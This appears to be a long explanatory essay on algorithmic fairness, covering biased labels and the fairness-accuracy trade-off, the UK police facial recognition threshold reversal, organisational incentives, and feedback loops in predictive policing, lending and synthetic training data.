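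The employer can close this gap by lowering group B's cut-off to 1.5. But it then accepts 31% of B's unqualified applicants, up from 16%, and its overall error rate for the group rises from 15.9% to 18.8%. Closing the gap therefore reduces accuracy here, even though every label is correct.

Dutta and colleagues prove that any fair classifier that is less than optimal on the given data is both fair and as accurate as possible on some "ideal" distributions. In the example, a cut-off of 1.5 would be the best choice for group B if its unqualified members averaged 0 instead of 1. But the theorem doesn't show that a better test would give them that average. Ideal distributions always exist, so their existence is not evidence that a particular dataset is biased.

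They also show that collecting more features can improve the separation between qualified and unqualified people and so reduce the trade-off. If group B took a second test that was as informative as the first, with independent errors, *C* would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the share of its qualified people wrongly rejected would fall to 7.9%, close to group A's rate.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) defines the ideal world as one in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. In that world, several measures of fairness are compatible with one another and with accuracy. Nobody can observe this world, so the researchers approximated it by adjusting the data. Fairness no longer reduced accuracy on the adjusted data, both in simulations, where they knew the ideal data, and on US mortgage records.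 For the mortgage records, this is partly because the adjustment removes the differences that made fairness reduce accuracy. The adjustment also requires the assumption that those differences are unjust, which the data alone cannot establish.

#### A test with two sets of labels

A stronger test needs data on real people with both biased labels and better ones. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used such a dataset, of 856 students, in *ABCFair*. Other researchers had asked people to predict how well the students would do at school, and the dataset also recorded how they actually did. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the human predictions, applied various methods to make the models fairer, and scored them against both sets of labels.

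Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the human predictions, as in most earlier studies, but more accurate when measured against the students' actual results. Methods that had looked better on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the actual results. A developer who had only the human predictions would therefore have tended to choose the wrong method.

This is the most direct evidence that biased labels can create an apparent trade-off, but it comes from one small dataset. Defrance and colleagues also acknowledge that the actual results are not free of bias, and call them unbiased only in comparison with the predictions.

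A fairness requirement also does not automatically undo the bias. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the health-risk algorithm means changing the labels of the right patients. Raising the scores of the wrong Black patients to equalise the groups' overall rates could make the data less accurate. Even correct labels may not be enough. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) compares a model's predictions for the same application with male-presenting and female-presenting details, and notes that the predictions can differ even if the model learned from unbiased labels. One possible reason is that an accurate model uses sex to infer something missing from the application.

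### Evidence from public services

On real problems, fairness can be cheap even when researchers score it on the recorded labels. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of returning to jail
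- safety inspections of apartment buildings and other shared housing in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 teachers' fundraising appeals on the website DonorsChoose.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that actually had the predicted problem, and fairness by comparing the share of each group's problem cases that the programme would reach. Without correction, the models heavily favoured some groups. In Johnson County, the programme would reach white people at a rate about 50% higher than non-white people, and in El Salvador the disparity between students who were old for their grade and other students was as high as 250%.

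The team used past data to set a separate cut-off for each group that would equalise these rates, then tested the cut-offs on later data. Fairness improved substantially, and accuracy changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings. None of the changes was statistically significant (*p*-values from 0.47 to 0.84). A more complicated approach, which picked the best model for each group separately, was no more accurate and did less to help Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up about 11% of the county's population.

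Menon and Williamson's formula helps to explain why accuracy fell so little. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people, each with a 52% chance of having the problem, with 50 others whose chance is 48%. It can expect to reach two fewer people with the problem, which lowers its accuracy by 0.4 points. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that such swaps have little effect on accuracy when lists are short, because there are many strong candidates on either side of the cut-off. They did not test this explanation directly.

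Their results don't depend on the labels being biased, so they are useful to an organisation that has no better labels. But the results don't show that the labels are right. The Kansas model predicted jail bookings, which reflect policing as well as people's behaviour.

#### Property taxes

In the United States, local governments tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined 26 million home sales between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. In 98% of counties, owners of cheaper homes paid tax on a larger share of their home's sale price than owners of expensive ones. Non-white Americans are more likely to own lower-value homes, so these valuation errors fall disproportionately on them.

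The main cause is poor data and models. An assessor who knows little about a house will tend to value it too close to the local average, overvaluing cheap houses and undervaluing expensive ones. Better information should therefore make the estimates more accurate and fairer.

The researchers tested this in two experiments. In the first, they compared a model that used the sale date and three facts about each property with one that used up to 12 more facts. In the second, they added census data about the neighbourhood to existing assessments.

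| | More property facts | Census data added |
|---|---|---|
| Counties tested | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant changes in accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved and the other got worse | 1 | 9 |

When accuracy and fairness both changed significantly, they almost always improved together. But in most counties, and in 85% of those in the census experiment, the two did not both change significantly.

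This is consistent with Menon and Williamson's argument because they compare models on the same data, while Smith and colleagues added information, which can improve the best available model. Assessors had plenty of room to improve, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical valuation models.

More accurate assessments are not always fairer. For one pair of measures, Smith and colleagues show that the change in fairness from model A to model B is

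½ × [(Var_B − Var_A) + (Bias²_A − Bias²_B) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)]

where Var is how much the model's estimates vary, Bias is its average error, and MSE is its average squared error. If the average error stays the same and the squared error falls, fairness improves as long as the estimates don't become much less varied. It can get worse if they bunch together. Appeals can also improve accuracy at the expense of fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Correcting only their overvaluations makes the assessments more accurate overall and shifts more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

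### When the trade-off is real

Accuracy and equal selection rates can conflict even when the labels are correct. If two groups are the same size, 60% of one and 40% of the other are qualified, and the data does not distinguish applicants within each group, then accepting only the first group makes 60% of decisions correct. Accepting everyone equalises the selection rates but makes only 50% of decisions correct.

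Fairness is also likely to reduce accuracy when the features are much less informative about one group than another, as in the test-score example. If nobody can improve the predictions for that group, the only way to equalise the error rates is to make more mistakes about the other group. Rodolfa and colleagues expect accuracy to fall more in programmes with more places, where closing a gap means moving the cut-offs further. Smith and colleagues say their findings may not apply to assessors who already use nearly all the available information well.

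The hardest cases have only one set of labels. Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with both biased and better labels are rare and often small. Without the better labels, a developer who sees accuracy fall can't tell whether the model has become worse or has stopped reproducing errors in the labels. Anyone can blame the labels for a fall in accuracy, so that explanation needs independent evidence, such as the medical records used to expose the bias in the health-risk algorithm.

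For data with only one set of labels, Defrance and colleagues propose choosing the largest acceptable gap between groups first, then picking the method that performs best within that limit. They tested this on US survey data by predicting who had public health insurance. They measured how well each model ranked people, on a scale where 50% is guessing, and limited how far the groups' average scores could differ. A model with no fairness correction reached 81.2%. One fairness method met every limit they tried without lowering that figure. Another missed some of the limits and reached only 63.0% on those it met.

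## Why organisations choose performance over fairness

Rodolfa and colleagues studied four public programmes in which the uncorrected models heavily favoured some groups, and found that making the models fairer barely reduced their accuracy. Organisations still often go without fairness, largely because of what they measure and reward.

### What researchers reward

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated, line by line, 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. They identified 59 values that researchers used to justify their work. Performance was among the most common, along with efficiency, novelty and generalisation (working well on new data). Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

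There may be little to say about harm in a paper about a mathematical technique, so omitting it doesn't prove that the researchers were indifferent to it. The papers also date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. But other researchers cite these papers heavily, so they show what kind of work gets recognition.

Researchers usually demonstrate performance on benchmarks, and they tend to use the same ones. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most research areas, researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets. Across the field, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

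Researchers reuse benchmarks because they can compare two methods only if they test both on the same data. But reuse also spreads a benchmark's omissions to everyone who relies on it, as happened with face analysis test sets made up mostly of light-skinned faces. A researcher who builds a more balanced test set gives up comparison with years of published scores.

### What companies reward

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers set goals as metrics, and ethical concerns were hard to express that way. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the ethics workers depended on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if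 they came from marginalised backgrounds.

If a company launches a product unless somebody proves harm, the burden of proof falls on the people who raise concerns about fairness. Suppose a new version of a product increases sales by 1% but works worse for one group of customers. The sales figure appears on a dashboard within days. To demonstrate the worse performance, someone needs to know which customers belong to the group, choose a measure of fairness and persuade colleagues that the measure matters. The company will therefore usually favour sales, even if no manager decides that fairness is unimportant.

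For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 people at large technology companies who worked on recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that each user sees. They relied more on intuitive measures of fairness than on those in academic papers. They had to fit fairness work around their own roles and the company's constraints, including the demands of legal and compliance staff.

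Interviews like these can show how a decision looks to the people involved, but not how common the problem is. Eleven people are too few to represent an industry, and those who agree to discuss fairness may care about it more than their colleagues do. Ethics staff may also blame metrics for a decision that managers made for other reasons. The British police's own documents are stronger evidence, because they record what the police gained and lost by choosing performance over fairness.

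### How the police search for a face

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. The official *Summary* (2025) of the system's test results puts its use at around 25,000 searches a month.

The software gives each photograph a score for how closely it resembles the suspect, then returns a list of the best matches. Police can also set a *match threshold*, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on the list. A higher threshold removes more of the wrong people, but it also removes the right person more often, particularly if the picture of the suspect is poor.

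One threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. Suppose the suspect's photograph is not in the database, so any match is false. The highest score in each search averages 0.65 for suspects from group A and 0.70 for suspects from group B. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how many of 100,000 searches for each group would return a false match.

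| Threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 135 | 2,275 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a small difference in average scores gives group B 17 times as many false matches. Raising the threshold to 0.9 almost eliminates them for both groups. The algorithm is just as likely to give strangers in group B higher scores, but those scores now rarely reach the threshold.

### A month at a higher threshold

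The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the police facial recognition system. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest false matches when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match.

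According to the council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, this greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month. Its documents say the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

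The council therefore knew that the higher threshold was fairer and gave it up because it was less effective. The police may have lost less than the figures indicate, however. A search counts towards the 56% if it returns anyone at all, so software that returned a random face every time would score 100%. Some of the lost leads were false matches, and losing those should have saved officers work. To measure the real loss, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.

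### The laboratory's results

The published version of the tests, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets under 18. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among six combinations of sex and ethnicity.

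To measure false matches, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who did not appear in the photographs searched. The table gives the share of these searches that returned a match at a threshold of 0.8.

| Person searched for | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
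| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise, because in a test of this size 0.04% can amount to only one or two false matches, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The rate is also much higher for Black women than for Black men, with one search in ten returning a false match compared with one in 250.

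A false match harms someone in the database whose photograph appears on the list, rather than the person in the search image. The person harmed presumably tends to resemble the suspect in sex, age and ethnicity. These results also show only that the algorithm makes more errors for some groups, not why it does. Its training data may be responsible.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches. It put the right person first in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. But it found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The higher threshold removed the gap in false positives but left a gap in true matches, which could mean that police solve fewer crimes by Black suspects. If the victims of those crimes are more often Black, the higher threshold also harms Black people.

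#### Which setting do the police use?

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The official *Summary* states that at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. The figure at 0.9 was about 92%, so the police must be using a lower threshold, and the result of no false matches at 0.9 does not apply to their searches. The rates at 0.8 may not apply either.

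The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, and a search of more photographs has more chances to find a wrong one. If each comparison had the same independent chance *p* of a false match, the false positive rate for a search of *N* photographs would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Multiplying *N* by 100 would turn a rate of 0.04% into about 3.9%. This estimate is rough because real comparisons are not independent and the police database has a different mix of people. But it suggests false matches could be much more common in practice than in the test at the same threshold.

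### The case for the lower threshold

The police had a serious reason for wanting more leads, since a missed match may leave a violent offender free. In a statement that DESIblitz published, the police chiefs' lead for the database said the decision to restore the original threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The official *Summary* adds that searches can help identify missing or dead people.

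At a higher threshold, the police may also lose more true matches than the laboratory's test suggests. Most of the photographs in the test were sharp and showed the person facing the camera. The right person is likely to score lower in a blurred image from a security camera, so a threshold that loses 8% of true matches in the laboratory could lose many more in a real investigation. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of the images.

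The police and the Home Office also argue that the software makes no decisions. According to the *Summary*, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. After learning of the bias, the police chiefs reissued their training and guidance. Their documents show that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

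### The case against it

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time, which the forces did not mention when they complained about losing leads.

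The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Police can question an innocent person, or search for information about them, without arresting them, and nobody knows how often that has happened. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says the Metropolitan Police detained him for 30 minutes after its live cameras wrongly identified him. That was a different system, which scans people as they walk past, but his case would not have appeared in a count of arrests.

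Human review can reduce the number of people harmed without making the harm more equal. Suppose reviewers miss the error in one in 20 searches that return a false match, whatever the person's race or sex. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.8, police would pursue the wrong person in about 0.5% of searches for Black women who are not in the database and 0.002% of those for white people. Review would prevent 95% of the errors in each group but leave the ratio between them unchanged. Reviewers would narrow that ratio only if they were better at rejecting false matches for the groups with more of them, which the laboratory did not test.

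The task is also difficult because the software selects the faces that look most like the suspect. In the health-care study, doctors made the final decision about who enrolled and corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

#### What the inspectors found

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police forces use these searches. This included whether the bias had affected people, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

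CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's November 2026 report. UK police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their use of the system and kept some custody photographs they should have deleted.

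These findings weaken the argument that human checks protect people from the bias, but they do not show how often the checks fail. Missing records make the failure rate harder to discover, since someone could become a suspect without any record that a face search was the reason.

### Who took part in the decision

The forces that lost leads complained to the police chiefs within weeks. The people whom the software wrongly listed could not complain, because they didn't know. The data protection regulator didn't know about the bias either, until about 14 months after the police chiefs learned of it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

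Ministers knew much earlier, in October 2024, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. The Home Office received the laboratory's final report in April 2025 and published an updated version that December. The *Summary* published with it mentions the reissued guidance and a replacement algorithm, but not the month when the system ran at a higher threshold. The APCC, which represents the commissioners who oversee police forces, responded that the system had "a concerning in-built bias".

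As in the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, only the benefit had been measured. The police chiefs could see that possible matches had fallen by three-quarters under the higher threshold, but they had no figure for how many innocent people it had spared.

Ministers also describe the benefits of facial recognition in numbers. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), they credit a trial of live cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests and report that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests resulted directly from the trial, but crime could have fallen for other reasons. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, reports in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that ten forces owned live facial recognition and used it regularly by February 2026.

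### Was there a better option?

The police chiefs chose between two settings of the same software, but they could also have changed the software. An update in 2021 had increased correct matches sevenfold in Home Office tests, although false positives remained higher for women than for men. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that by 2025 Cognitec had released newer versions than the one in use, and that its algorithms had improved markedly since 2018 in public tests of differences between groups.

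The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory repeated its test with the same photographs and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a false match, so on these photographs the police would not have to choose between effectiveness and fairness.

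The threshold still matters, however. The laboratory also tested Idemia's algorithm at two settings outside that range:

| | Lower threshold (2,010) | Higher threshold (7,727) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | False matches | Missed matches |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Significant differences by age | 8.2% at ages 21–29, 2.8% at 42–76 | None listed |
| Significant differences by ethnicity | None listed | 7.5% for Black people, 4.8% for white people, 2.6% for Asian people |
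| Significant differences by sex | None listed | 6.4% for women, 3.6% for men |

The laboratory's key findings list no significant difference by ethnicity or sex, even at a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches. That is a clear improvement on the Cognitec software. At the higher threshold, the algorithm missed Black women most often, in 9.8% of searches.

The Home Office overstates the evidence when it describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Sixty of the 401 volunteers were Black women, so the test included only about 590 searches for Black women who were not in the database. If their true false positive rate were 0.3%, and the searches were independent, a test of that size would have a 17% chance of finding no false positives. The photographs were also clearer than many that police use, and the real database is far larger.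 With poor images, the police may again find that a threshold with no false matches gives them too few leads.

In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026, but in November 2026 it said forces could begin using it "from next year".

### When pressure rewards fairness

An organisation that pursues performance will also pursue fairness if customers, regulators or courts make unfairness expensive. The companies named in *Gender Shades* responded by reducing the accuracy gaps between groups in their products. NIST's public tests give other vendors a similar incentive, because a police force can look up how an algorithm performs for different groups before buying it. Cognitec's results improved while such tests were public, although this doesn't show that the tests caused the improvement.

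Buyers can also make fairness part of what they pay for. If a ministry buys only software that passes a bias test, a vendor's income depends on passing it, so the vendor starts to measure its own product partly by fairness. The Home Office tested Idemia's algorithm for differences between groups before using it. On 4 November 2026, it announced that it wants to make rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race compulsory for police technologies. It also plans a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

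The new body will take over the work of several existing ones and have powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will judge whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. Parliament has not yet passed the legislation.

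A compulsory test alone would not have prevented what happened in 2024. The Home Office had already commissioned an independent test, which found the bias, and the police chiefs responded by raising the threshold for a month. Outside pressure could have supported the higher threshold only if outsiders had known about it. The rules would therefore need to cover the threshold that police actually use, and require police to publish the test results or at least report them promptly to the regulator.

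## How biased outputs return as new training data

The police chiefs could reverse their choice of threshold within a month, but a biased decision is harder to reverse once its results are in the next model's training data. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data used to train it or its successors. Some loops amplify a bias, so the gap between groups grows with each round. Others only preserve it, because the new data contain nothing that could correct the bias.

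### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they find there, and those records feed the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 60 of the 100 crimes on record come from district A. The urn then holds 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Each day, the police do the following:

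1. They draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching district, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. If A has *n* of the *N* records, its expected share after the next recorded crime is

(*n* + *n*/*N*) ÷ (*N* + 1) = *n*/*N*.

The expected share therefore stays at 60%, however much data the police collect. In any one city, chance in the early records moves the share up or down before it settles, usually between 50% and 69%. If the police had started with only ten records, six of them from A, the range would be 30% to 86%. Nothing in this process moves the share towards the correct figure of 50%. If the police chose the district by tossing a coin instead, the share would eventually approach 50%.

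If the crime rates differ even slightly, the loop amplifies the difference. Ensign and colleagues show that when a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 52%. But if A started with 60 records and B with 40, B would not overtake A until after roughly 65,000 patrols, so the police could over-patrol A for years before they over-patrolled B.

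Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the records included only crimes found by officers. When residents' reports count as much as officers' findings, the researchers' formula gives that district about 60% of patrols. This result assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime.

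Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find, with a larger share discarded where there are more patrols. Suppose 600 patrols go to district A and 400 to district B, and a tenth of the patrols in each find a crime. The police keep 40% of the 60 crimes from A and 60% of the 40 from B, which leaves 24 from each. The software doesn't need to change. In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates, although the results remained noisy. It accounts only for where officers go, so bias remains if they record minor offences in one district that they would overlook in the other.

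### From Oakland to real patrols

PredPol, one of the best-known predictive policing products, used a formula borrowed from the study of earthquakes:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θω*e*^(−ω × time since the crime)

Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The parameters θ and ω determine how large the increase is and how quickly it fades.

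In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of this algorithm on Oakland's drug crime reports from 2010. It would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021), and repeatedly sent officers back to the same places, even where health surveys implied a different pattern of drug use. The simulation used drug crimes, which police mostly discover themselves, whereas most such software relies on crimes that victims report, such as burglary.

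The Markup later analysed predictions that PredPol had actually made for police forces. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the analysis found that there were often orders of magnitude more predictions in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. If officers followed the predictions, they patrolled those neighbourhoods more, but the analysis doesn't show whether a feedback loop caused the difference in predictions.

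A randomised trial of predictive policing in Los Angeles found no sign that it made arrests more biased. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of 20 small target areas. An algorithm picked the areas on some days, chosen at random, and a human analyst picked them on the others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reported no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested (*p* = 0.70). Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

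The trial could not rule out a feedback loop. It lasted less than eight months in each division, and because the two methods alternated, any effect one had on the crime records would also have affected the other. The human analysts may have been biased too. Brantingham and Mohler had also co-written an earlier paper on the same trial, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

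Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's method with ordinary maps of crime density, which police have long used to find "hot spots". They simulated 300 days in Baltimore, using real crime records and eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight combinations and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But under PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread between neighbourhoods over time in all eight. Patrols also became less even in six combinations when police used maps of the past month's crimes, and in three when the maps used a longer history.

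PredPol's method shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes. Unlike in the urn model, the amplification of bias appeared and disappeared as the pattern of real crime changed. The simulation assumed that the city's records included every crime and that patrols deterred none, so it is better evidence about how the methods behave than about what happened in Baltimore. It still suggests that replacing the software with a simple map would not remove the feedback loop.

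### When nobody sees the rejected applicants' results

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a model estimates that applicants with no credit history have a 40% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 80%, and the lender requires 70%. The lender rejects them all, so it collects no repayment records that could correct the estimate in the next model. If the model instead estimated 80% when the true figure was 40%, the lender would accept them, most would default, and training on those records would lower the next model's estimate. New data therefore correct overestimates of repayment but not underestimates that lead to rejection.

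*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare, financial audits and content moderation. In each, someone has to decide to test, investigate or accept before there is an outcome to record.

Missing outcomes also distort fairness checks. The hypothetical medical school described earlier rejected 12 suitable applicants from group A and 16 from group B. If it calculated its equal opportunity gap using only the people it interviewed, it would leave out all 28, and the gap would fall from 20 points to zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls checking only accepted people "naive".

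Past discrimination can also lead the next model to favour the group that was discriminated against, as *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows. Suppose applicants with the same CV have productivity scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a manager can judge each applicant's score at interview. The manager hires white applicants who would score above 50, but Black applicants only if they would score above 70. The white people hired average 75 and the Black people hired average 85. A model trained on their productivity, with race as a feature, will prefer Black applicants, although the two groups of applicants are equally productive.

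This reversal requires an accurate record of productivity and a manager who hires at least some Black applicants. If the model is trained to predict the manager's decisions, as it was at St George's, it copies the discrimination.

Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that extrapolate from accepted applicants or give some of them more weight. These estimates can be wrong if rejected applicants differ from accepted ones in ways the data do not record. In the hiring example, the rejected applicants would all score below the people hired, so estimates based on those hired would be too high for both groups.

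A more reliable method is to accept a few applicants at random from those the model would reject. If the lender in the example made 50 such loans, about 40 borrowers would repay, and the next model's training data would include evidence that the estimate was wrong. But the lender would lose money if the model had been right, and an organisation that judges the model by this year's profit has little reason to take that risk.

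### Models that learn from other models

AI-generated text and images enter training data when developers collect them from the web or generate them deliberately. A model trained on this *synthetic data* can inherit the mistakes of the model that produced it. Over several generations of models, rare cases tend to disappear, a process called *model collapse*. For example, a group that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. A model trained only on a sample without the group can't bring it back.

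Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained up to 40 generations of image classifiers, each on labels the previous one had produced. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%. On the harder set, the gap in error rates between groups grew by about 20 percentage points. When each generation also trained on pictures from an earlier image generator, faces from the smaller group in one dataset vanished. In another face dataset, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups remained stable.

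A developer could easily miss the decline. When the researchers scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate, with no gap between groups.

Results for language models are less consistent. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. In one version the model completed the openings of real biographies, and in the other it imitated three real examples. After each round, they tested how often it picked a person's profession correctly from two options. The table shows the typical gap in accuracy between men and women in the same profession, in percentage points.

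| Extra rounds of training | Human text only | Own text, from real openings | Own text, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The gap grew when the model trained on synthetic text but not when it trained on human text. In the version with real openings, the model was initially 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and 43 points better after five rounds. Meanwhile its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, so a developer who watched only that figure would have thought the model was getting better.

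In the last column, the gap closed again, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell to 25%, about what guessing would achieve. The results were also noisy. In the version with real openings, the gap for fashion models swung from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's in a single round. When the researchers restarted from the original model each time, instead of continuing to train the same one, the gap still ended at about 18 or 19 points.

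### Why some loops don't amplify bias

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues did not consistently find the amplification of bias they expected. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs in two datasets with Stable Diffusion images, then trained new models on the altered datasets. In image searches on one dataset, the gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. Half of the results for the image-search model showed no clear trend.

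One explanation is that the original photographs were already about as unbalanced as the generated ones. Another is that Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which left less information about gender to learn. If so, better image generators could make the bias worse. The experiment also covered only one round, and gaps too small to notice in one round could add up over many.

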